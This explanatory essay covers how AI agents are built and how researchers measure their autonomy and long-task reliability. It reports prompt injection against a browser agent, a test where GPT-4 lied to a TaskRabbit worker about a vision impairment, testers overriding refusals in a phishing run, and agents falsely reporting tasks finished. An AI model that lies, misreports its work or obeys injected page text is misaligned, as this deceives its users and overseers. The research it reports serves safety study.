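A working agent needs very few tools. In *Self-Forking Agents*, the developer Eidhof gives the example of Pi. It has only four tools, which let it read, write and edit files and run shell commands. The shell matters most, since the model can use it to start almost any program on the machine.

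Without tools, a model in a loop can only write more text for itself to read. It might work out the right fix for the median function, but it couldn't save it or find out whether the tests pass.

Tools alone don't make a chat assistant an agent. ChatGPT now has a Chat mode and a Work mode, and both can use plugins that connect to services such as Gmail and Slack. Some connected apps let ChatGPT take actions in the other service during an ordinary conversation. The two modes differ mainly in how much ChatGPT does before the person's next turn. OpenAI recommends Chat for questions and quick edits, and Work for tasks that take several steps and end in a result to review.

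### Who writes the next message

An agent loop gives the model the result of its last tool call in place of the person's next message. Without the loop, a model with tools takes one action and then waits for the person to reply.

Since October 2026, Codex has been able to predict the user's next message and show it in the message box. The user can press Tab to accept the suggestion, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't send it. If the software sent each suggestion automatically, the conversation could continue without the user.

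A model that predicted the user's messages itself would also run in a loop, but this would be a poor substitute for running tools. A test report gives the model new information, such as that the code now fails on lists of odd length, while a predicted message contains only the model's guess at what the user would say. The useful change is therefore to have a computer's response take the person's place in the conversation.

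### Memory within and between runs

A long run eventually fills the context window. If the window holds W tokens and each step adds k, it fills after about W/k steps, or 200 steps for a window of 200,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens per step. Scaffolds get past this limit by compaction, replacing the history with a summary. If the summary takes s tokens, the agent then gets another (W − s)/k steps, or 180 with a summary of 20,000 tokens, and the scaffold can repeat this as often as needed. Any detail that the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent saved it in a file.

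Compaction keeps one run going. For an agent to continue a project the next day, the scaffold must also store notes or the session itself. OpenAI's Agents API, which entered public beta in September 2026, handles compaction and recovery from failures, and stores sessions so that an agent can resume its work later.

More memory helps with some tasks but not others. Older OpenClaw documentation describes two ways to run a background check. The check could use the whole main conversation, which let the model connect a new email with something the user had mentioned earlier, or it could start fresh, which suits a daily report that shouldn't depend on yesterday's chat. A dot uses the same memory in text messages and the ChatGPT app, so a user can start a request in one and continue it in the other.

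An agent without memory across runs can still finish a task in a single run, but it can't monitor an internet bill for price rises because it would have no record of last month's price.

### Timers and events

A language model does nothing between calls, so an always-on agent needs other software to wake it. In outline, that software puts a second loop around the agent loop:

```
repeat:
    wait for a message, a scheduled time or an event
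    text = standing instructions + saved notes + what happened
    run the agent loop on text
```

Earlier versions of OpenClaw did this with a "heartbeat". The scaffold called the model every 30 minutes by default to check the inbox, calendar and notifications in one turn. OpenClaw recommended separate scheduled tasks for anything that needed exact timing, such as a 9 a.m. report. OpenClaw's *Automation*, a guide to the current version, treats the periodic checks as ordinary scheduled jobs too. If a check finds nothing that needs attention, the model can return `NO_REPLY` and the user gets no message.

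Events can also start a run. OpenClaw can start its agent when an email arrives or when another service sends a web request. ChatGPT has had a similar feature since September 2026. A user can ask it to prepare a summary whenever new information appears in a particular channel.

Somebody has usually chosen in advance what triggers a message from the software, though an unexpected message can look like initiative to the person who gets it. A more open-ended design lets the software choose what to follow up on. OpenClaw tried this with "inferred commitments", an optional feature that identified likely follow-ups from conversation, such as asking how a job interview had gone. It removed the feature in August 2026 and now tells users to create an explicit job instead.

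OpenAI is moving the other way, promising in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and checks whether the shop will match the lower price. The user never asked about the television, but the dot is still following a general instruction to be helpful and using records the user gave it access to.

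### Accounts and permissions

An agent that can browse the web still can't book a flight or read someone's email without access to an account. CSET described two solutions in 2024. The person can log in when necessary, which requires them to be available, or can let the agent work unattended by sharing credentials beforehand or letting it use a browser that is already logged in.

Dots use the second. They can sign in to websites with passwords stored in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they will soon have their own email addresses. A user could then copy a dot into an email thread as they would a colleague.

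Some permissions are only text in the model's input. OpenClaw's "standing orders", for example, give an agent lasting authority to run particular programmes of work, and the scaffold adds them to the input in every session. The model can misread them or fail to follow them. OpenClaw also has plugin hooks, code that can intercept a tool call before it runs, so a hook can block payments whatever the model writes.

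Wider access makes an agent more useful but also easier to misuse. In 2025, security researchers found that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, an attack known as prompt injection. A chat model that read the same page might give a strange answer, but an agent logged in to the user's accounts might carry out the commands. OpenClaw's email trigger reduces this risk by accepting messages only from approved senders and reading them in a separate session.

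### Budgets and stopping rules

A bare loop can run forever if the model keeps repeating the same action, so scaffolds add limits on steps, time or money.

An always-on agent needs more than this because the timer keeps starting new runs. A check every 30 minutes means 48 runs a day, and if each sends 20,000 tokens, the agent uses almost a million tokens a day even if it does nothing for its owner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the need for computing power was one reason OpenAI first offered Dots only on its more expensive plans.

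Stopping such an agent means cancelling its jobs as well as interrupting its current run. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 leading agents and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others ran by themselves but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the one in use.

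A bigger budget lets an agent try more things but doesn't guarantee a better result. In *JIT-Agent*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran two models in six scaffolds on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research. With both models, the open-source scaffold OpenCode used the most tokens and had the second-lowest score.

### Human approval

Once software carries out the actions, developers have to decide which ones should still wait for a person.

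When an agent asks for approval depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line coding agents asked before editing files or running commands. The browser agents that asked did so mainly at logins and payments, and Comet, once started, continued without asking. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default but can run without it when an event triggers them.

Dots fall between these extremes. Users decide what a dot may do on its own. In OpenAI's television example, the dot starts the refund request only after the user approves. Purchases also need the user's approval and go through ChatGPT Wallet, which is currently available in the US.

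Removing approval lets an agent use its existing abilities without waiting, but gives it no new ones. Keeping approval is an incomplete safeguard, since people who approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call this "rubber stamping" and worry that a misaligned agent could exploit it to get risky actions through.

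### Training on multi-step tasks

A developer could put all these parts around a model trained only to converse. The resulting agent would often fail, because conversational training gives a model little practice at choosing a tool, reading an error message or remembering a constraint twenty steps later.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such practice adds when the loop stays the same. It used TravelPlanner, a test in which a model plans a trip with six search tools and a local database that includes flights and hotels. A plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement, including the budget, the traveller's preferences and common-sense rules such as not inventing a hotel.

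They started with Qwen2.5, a family of text-only models from Alibaba, and ran it in a ReAct loop. The version with 7 billion weights succeeded on 0.1% of 1,000 test trips. They then trained it in two stages:

1. **Imitation.** A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted 5,000 trips. Wu and colleagues kept 1,198 successful runs, with an average of nine tool calls each, and trained Qwen2.5 to reproduce them. Its success rate rose to 19.7%.
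2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model made eight attempts at each of 1,000 new trips, and a program scored the finished plans. After repeated rounds of this, its success rate reached 62.8%.

Even the version with 1.5 billion weights rose from zero to 34.9%. Kimi K2.5, a far larger model without this training, stayed below 15%.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Wu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight models on seven unrelated sets of questions, with only a Wikipedia search tool. The average score rose from 18.1% before training to 41.9% after imitation, then fell to 36.7% after the version of reinforcement learning that worked best for trips. A different scoring rule gave 42.9% on the questions and 58.9% on the trips. Practice on one task can teach a model to use tools in general, but too much emphasis on that task can reduce some of this broader ability.

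### Four kinds of system compared

The table shows typical arrangements. Individual products vary, and many chat assistants now have features from the columns to their right.

| | Plain chat window | Chat assistant with tools | Coding agent | Always-on personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | Search and connected apps | Shell and file editor | Browser, email, calendar, often a whole computer |
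| Next message | The person writes it | The scaffold adds a few tool results, then the person writes | The scaffold adds tool results until the task ends | The same, and a timer or event can begin the next run |
| Memory | Current conversation | Conversation and saved facts about the user | Project files, notes and compacted history | Notes and standing instructions kept across runs |
| What starts work | A message | Usually a message | Usually a message | Messages, schedules and events |
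| Accounts | None | Those the person connects | Project folder, sometimes a code-hosting account | Many of the owner's accounts, sometimes its own |
| Stopping rule | End of the reply | End of the turn | Task finished, or a limit on steps, time or cost | Each run ends, but the job lasts until someone cancels it |
| Approval | The person carries out every action | Before some actions in other services | Before edits or commands, unless the user allows them | For selected actions, such as purchases |
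| Model's training | Conversation | Conversation and tool calls | Long runs with tools and tests | Often the same as for a coding agent |

### How published schemes divide the same ground

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid drawing a line between agents and other software. They identify four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

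- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without being told how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as though it had been designed to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic and do the rest. Directness of impact depends on whether the system has tools and accounts and can act without approval. The other three depend more on the model, since a scaffold can accept a vague goal but can't make the model good at working out how to achieve it.

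Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator, but they repeat fixed movements and affect only the product they are making. Under this distinction, they are autonomous but not agents. An OpenClaw job that sends the same reminder every morning is much like these robots.

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by how much its designers expect the user to take part, and they name their five levels after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a hypothetical agent that studies generative AI's effect on the American economy, using the same model and tools at every level.

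| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises papers when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the user which literature to explore and changes its plan in response |
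| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs a password or a decision on something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can certainly make a very capable agent ask before every step, but capability still limits how much autonomy is useful. If a developer removed every approval from an agent that plans 0.1% of trips correctly, nobody would want to use it. Feng and colleagues account for this in their proposed test, which starts with no help from the user and adds help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's autonomy level then depends on the help it needed.

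The approach has spread to business. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to help organisations sort their own agents by risk, with stricter controls for higher levels.

The first *AI Agent Index* (2025) used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to decide what to include. For the new edition, Staufer and colleagues set more concrete requirements. An agent has to operate at level 2 or above, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, choose its own tools and adapt to new tasks. A plain chat window would fail most of these requirements, even with a highly capable model.

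Staufer and colleagues then assigned autonomy levels to the 30 products that qualified. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. Business agents were at level 1 or 2 while someone was designing them, and between 3 and 5 once in use. ChatGPT was at level 1 in ordinary chat and between 3 and 5 in its "deep research" mode. Since nearly all of these products use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, much of the difference in autonomy must come from the products built around them. However, the researchers based the levels on public documents and didn't test how the agents behaved.

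People use "fully autonomous" in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents aren't yet in operation, but Staufer and colleagues put some existing products at level 5. A browser agent can reach that level because its user can't intervene during a task, even though it does nothing until somebody gives it the task. Feng's levels describe what happens during a run and give little information about who or what started it.

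### What Auto-GPT was missing

Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in 2023, shows that a scaffold isn't enough. It put a loop around OpenAI's chat models. A user supplied a goal, and the software let the model break it into steps, search the web, save files and continue without a new message each time. Auto-GPT therefore had most of the parts in the coding agent's column.

CSET called it an early example of software that turns a language model into an agent, but found that the agents of that period were mostly too unreliable for real use. They had trouble recovering from unexpected events and couldn't reliably work out the clicks and keystrokes needed to buy the cheapest flight. Developers tried to fix this with more scaffolding, including prompts that made the model criticise its own plans or delegate work to other models.

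Some researchers had expected that better models would need only fine-tuning and fairly simple scaffolding to act as agents. That has largely happened for coding. Mini-swe-agent has fewer parts than Auto-GPT had, yet it can resolve most of the software issues in its benchmark, mainly because it uses a much better model.

Newer models differ in size, data and general training as well as in practice with tools, so this comparison can't show which change in the model mattered. Wu and colleagues changed only the later training, so their experiment is more informative. It supports Sutton's view that learning from consequences matters. It also fits Kambhampati's account of a checker used during training, since the finished model planned new trips without one.

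### From suggested code to executed code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers some evidence about the opposite change, in which models that could already write code began to run it. It tracks how many lines of code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's shared codebase per day. The figure stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although in the last part of that period engineers could already ask a chatbot for short pieces of code and paste them into their editors. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

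This fits the example of the failing test, where the loop took over the copying that a person had done between repairs. But it isn't a controlled experiment. During 2025, Claude also got better at coding, Anthropic released new models and its coding agent, Claude Code, and staff may have changed how they worked. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and probably overstate the gain in productivity. The timing suggests that being able to run code was important, but measuring how important would require comparing the same model with and without permission to run it.

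### Changing the scaffold and the model separately

Zhang and colleagues varied both the model and the scaffold, but did not remove the loop. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a text-only model, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Flash in the same six scaffolds. Five were existing products, including Claude Code and Codex. The sixth came from their own system, which writes a new scaffold for each task. Two of the tests covered web research, and another, AgentIF-Oneday, covered everyday office tasks.

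The last two columns below are averages calculated from their scores. One shows how much the score changed with a different model in the same scaffold, and the other shows how much it changed, up or down, with a different scaffold around the same model.

| Test | DeepSeek, worst to best scaffold | Qwen, worst to best scaffold | Change of model | Change of scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 69.9–85.1 | 60.8–74.2 | 9.7 points | 6.2 points |
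| xBench-DeepSearch | 65.0–82.0 | 36.0–70.0 | 19.8 points | 11.5 points |
| AgentIF-Oneday | 48.1–66.9 | 34.2–58.3 | 11.8 points | 10.2 points |

DeepSeek beat Qwen in all 18 matched comparisons, so the model had the more consistent effect. But on all three tests, Qwen in its best scaffold beat DeepSeek in its worst. Zhang and colleagues write that the scaffold "can dominate" the model's contribution, which is true of the extremes in this table but not of the averages. The scaffold would also have looked less important if the two models had been further apart in ability.

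The effect extends beyond these two models. In a separate comparison of six models on four tests, scaffolds written by Zhang and colleagues' system beat a plain ReAct loop in all 24 combinations of model and test, by an average of 7.6 points. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers were evaluating their own system and sampled only 50 or 100 tasks per test.

All six scaffolds gave the model tools and fed the results back, so the experiment compares better and worse agents and doesn't measure how either model would do in a chat window. There is less evidence about individual parts. Voyager did much worse in Minecraft without the step that checked whether it had succeeded, but removing that step from a different agent might have a very different effect.

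### Finishing a task and starting one

The parts that help an agent finish a task are mostly different from those that let it act without being asked. To finish a task, an agent first needs a way to execute commands, because otherwise the model never sees what its commands did. Karnofsky was right that execution separates a tool from an agent. It is also the easiest part to add, as Auto-GPT showed, but it did little good until models got better at using the results. Training on multi-step tasks is the explanation for that improvement with the best experimental support. Memory matters more as tasks get longer.

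Timers, accounts and permission to act without approval add little to an agent's skill, but they determine whether it can act while its user is asleep and whose money it can spend. Feng and colleagues describe a program that runs continuously in the background without supervision but can only use a calculator. It is highly autonomous in their sense and almost harmless. A capable coding model with the same freedom, a browser and somebody's passwords could do much more harm.

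OpenAI's current products show that this last step depends little on the model's weights. Its release notes list GPT-6 Astra as the model behind the Pro reasoning option in chat, one of the models in Codex, and the model that powers Dots. In a chat window, Astra only answers the user's questions, while in a dot the same model has a computer, a memory and a list of things to watch, and may send the next message without waiting for the user.

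## Whether long runs hold together

An agent that works while its owner is asleep has nobody to catch its mistakes, and a longer run gives it more chances to make them. LeCun has put this worry into a short formula. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, whatever happened in the steps before it. The chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is then

P(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun originally applied the formula to the tokens of a single reply, but it applies equally well to the steps of an agent loop.

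Now suppose the agent catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the chance of getting through 100 steps becomes

(1 − 0.1 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The 37% figure applies only if every mistake ruins the run, but the agent that repaired the median function recovered from its mistake and got it right on the second attempt. The 90% figure applies only if the agent notices nine mistakes in ten and can undo the damage. This is plausible when the agent is writing code with good tests, but much less so when it has emailed the wrong person. Both figures also depend on mistakes being independent and equally likely at every step.

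Repairs slow the decline, but the chance of success still falls by the same proportion with each step. It drops to half after 69 steps without repairs and after 693 when the agent catches 90% of its mistakes, so the agent can run about ten times as long with the same chance of success. To go much further, it would have to catch a larger share of its mistakes or make fewer of them as the run went on. The formula doesn't show whether real agents do either.

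### Four simple agents in 2023

Early agents recovered badly from mistakes. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes METR's test of four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Each ran in a loop much like ReAct's, and three could also use a text-based browser and hand parts of the job to new copies of the model. The agents worked only through text, so when one task required counting the dogs in a picture, the researchers expected the agent to find image-recognition software or ask a person.

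The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a folder to obtaining a (consenting) student's Harvard login with a phishing email. The agents completed only the easiest ones. They often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but got stuck when something unexpected happened.

The phishing run shows how an early mistake can affect later steps. The main agent asked a copy of itself to research the student but didn't mention Harvard. The copy found a different person with the same name, and the agent then wrote an email personalised for that person. The run went on for more than a hundred actions, but the model refused to continue ten times and the overseers rewrote each refusal so that it would carry on, so the run wasn't completely unattended.

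METR's later paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compares 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 with 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information nobody had pointed them to.

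### How METR measures a time horizon

Counting completed tasks doesn't show how performance changes with length. METR therefore started to measure time horizons, by a method it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
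2. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours and β is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on 30-minute tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

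METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) describes a horizon as the amount of human labour that the agent can replace half the time, and successful agents are usually several times faster than people. The people used for comparison are new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

| Model | 50% horizon | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of early 2024 | About 4 minutes | In a range where length has little effect on difficulty for AI |
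| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 1 hour 45 minutes | 95% interval from 50 minutes to 3 hours 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | 7 hours 11 minutes if METR uses only its private tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | At least 16 hours | Above the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably |

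The Opus 4.1 interval comes from METR (2025), the Opus 4.5 interval from Kwa, and the two Opus 4.6 figures from an analysis by METR's Alexander Barry (2026). The Claude models in the table also accept images, but METR's tasks are mostly software work, which an agent does by writing code and commands.

The increase from 4 minutes to 16 hours is almost eight doublings in about two years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, and every seven months before that. METR published its next update, with much longer tasks, in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

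The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical people by as much as people normally differ from one another.

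An early doubling may also have been easier than a later one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

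There are far fewer estimates for text-only models. METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models from late 2024. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a text-only model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A commenter on *how far behind are open models* gives its 50% horizon as 58 minutes, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. METR had tested no newer Chinese model at the time of the comment. These results are consistent with a lag of some months behind the leading laboratories, which could have many causes besides the lack of images.

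### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that LeCun's formula has a close relative in physics. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent might fail at a constant rate, as a radioactive atom decays. The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life, and the chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is LeCun's calculation with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Ord reasoned that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps.

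Under Ord's model, a task with an 80% chance of success has length t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. In its 2025 paper, METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The gap was wider still for Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours, but the measured one was only a little over one hour.

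Some of that gap comes from the curve METR fits. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and those failures flatten the whole curve. Barry counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had only improved. The two horizons were still further apart than Ord's model predicts.

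A flatter curve means that agents do worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than we would expect from their half-life. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" (the hazard rate is the risk of failing at each moment, given that the run hasn't already failed). He concluded that this risk declines as a task goes on. If he is right, an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second.

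Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half suit it badly, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the one-hour result with a single constant failure rate would predict about 1% at eight hours. The risk of failure seems to fall with length, even though it is constant within each task, because the long tasks that the agent completes are the ones that suit it.

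Zhao proves that this is always possible when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR's usually is. Such a curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays level or rises during a task.

### What repeated runs add

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. When it attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours several times each, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time.

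On most of these tasks, GPT-5 either could do what the task required or couldn't, and another attempt made no difference. This is evidence against the view that agents fail because of random slips during a run, though such slips still matter for the remaining third of tasks.

Repeated runs can also help answer Ord's question. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, four attempts at a one-hour task have the same chance of all succeeding as one attempt at a similar four-hour task. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one, but Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 times shorter. Lengthening a task therefore reduced agents' chance of success more than repeating it did, which would mean the risk rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

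But that reading holds only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with two open reasoning models on an artificial task in which software could grade every step. In four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt. For one of the two models, asking for more steps made little difference when the lists stayed the same.

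So a model's error rate in LeCun's formula depends on how much text the model has to handle at once, and scaffold designers can change that amount.

### A million steps without a mistake

Researchers at Cognizant's AI laboratory took this idea to an extreme in November 2025. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how their system solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

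Each call to the language model handled a single move. The prompt gave the current position and the strategy, all in text, without the long history of earlier moves. The software asked for the same move several times and accepted the first answer to get a set number of votes, k, ahead of its rivals. If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

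1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose each vote is correct 99.8% of the time (p = 99.8%) and an answer wins once it leads by three votes (k = 3). Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is about 1 in 10^869. With voting, a wrong answer wins about eight times in a billion, and the whole run succeeds more than 99% of the time. Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong result about 500 times rarer, so even a very long run needs only a few more votes per step.

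This is a good answer to the claim that a system built from error-prone predictions must eventually fail. It is less informative about ordinary agents, because the researchers supplied the strategy and each move depended only on the current position. Voting also corrects only occasional errors. If the model gets a position wrong every time, the vote will choose the same wrong move, and GPT-5's results suggest that many failures on realistic tasks are of that kind.

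METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that discards this history loses information it needs. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could do one each.

### Three hours in a terminal

The tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 are closer to METR's example. Li and colleagues scored each run every 30 minutes for up to three hours, so their results show whether agents were still making progress or had started to do worse.

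Most models kept working through long runs. The median successful run took 57 minutes, with 42% of the solutions arriving after the first hour and 21% after the second. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which accepted only text when DeepSeek released it in April, was among the slowest. Its median successful run took 141 minutes and 147 steps. If each step had a 1% chance of ruining the run, only 23% of runs would survive 147 steps.

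GPT-6 Astra found nearly all its solutions within the first hour. On the set of tasks taken mostly from the benchmark's first version, two more hours raised its average score only from 0.53 to 0.56 out of 1. Its runs made little further progress, though they didn't collapse. Of the 77 tasks, 24 were not solved by any model, and half of those involved finding and repairing faults in a broken analysis. Li and colleagues blame the sustained debugging such work requires, since the agents were usually more than one step short of a solution.

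The agents also had help from the benchmark's software. The fastest models often reported that they had finished long before they had. The software checked each report and, if the work was incomplete, sent the agent back to continue. Outside a benchmark, many of those runs would have ended with a false report of success. This supports Kambhampati's point about outside checkers and weakens any claim that agents catch 90% of their own mistakes, because the software caught some of them.

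### Clear goals and short tasks

Most tasks in these tests have a definite goal that software can check. Real work often doesn't, and work that passes a check can still have problems that a person would spot. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* covered code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but the projects' maintainers would not have merged about half of them.

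Company data suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures about their own internal work with horizons estimated from METR's trend. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted scores on other benchmarks into METR horizons and the companies' work differs from METR's tasks in many ways besides length. It is still a strong reason not to read "a working week" as a week of ordinary office work.

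METR had also been running out of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. An agent that succeeds on nearly all of these tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that measurement is becoming more difficult.

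For that update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent doing this kind of work can spend days on a bad idea without getting an error message, so better debugging wouldn't help it much.

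## Whether a chat window keeps a capable model from acting

Long autonomous runs need software that carries out the model's commands. A plain chat window has no such software, so defenders of the tool view are literally right that people do the acting. But a reply still has effects when its reader runs the code in it, follows its advice or adopts its opinion, so the protection a chat window gives depends on what readers do.

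### The CAPTCHA test

According to Vice, OpenAI's 2023 account of GPT-4's safety testing described how the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA. Websites use these puzzles to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ran the test, later published a full log, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows that the testers helped a good deal. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that it couldn't process images and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher did the typing and clicking, took the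 screenshots and described each page in text.

GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. Logging in required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 decided to delegate this one to a copy of itself, but the copy couldn't see images either. The researcher deleted that thought and wrote in its place that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and entered the worker's answer, and the site presented another CAPTCHA. The worker then asked the question about robots. The worker accepted the excuse and sent a solution, but the CAPTCHA expired before GPT-4 could use it. The researcher stopped the test, and GPT-4 never got into the account.

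*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the episode as a case of a model taking initiative, because it "thought up a way" to get a human to solve the CAPTCHA. The log doesn't support this, since the prompt contained the idea of hiring someone and the researcher suggested going back to the same worker. GPT-4 did produce the lie without being told to, although the false name may have nudged it towards lying. The episode is better evidence that a text-only model can get people to do what it asks, since a stranger did so for a small fee after some polite messages.

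### Code and advice

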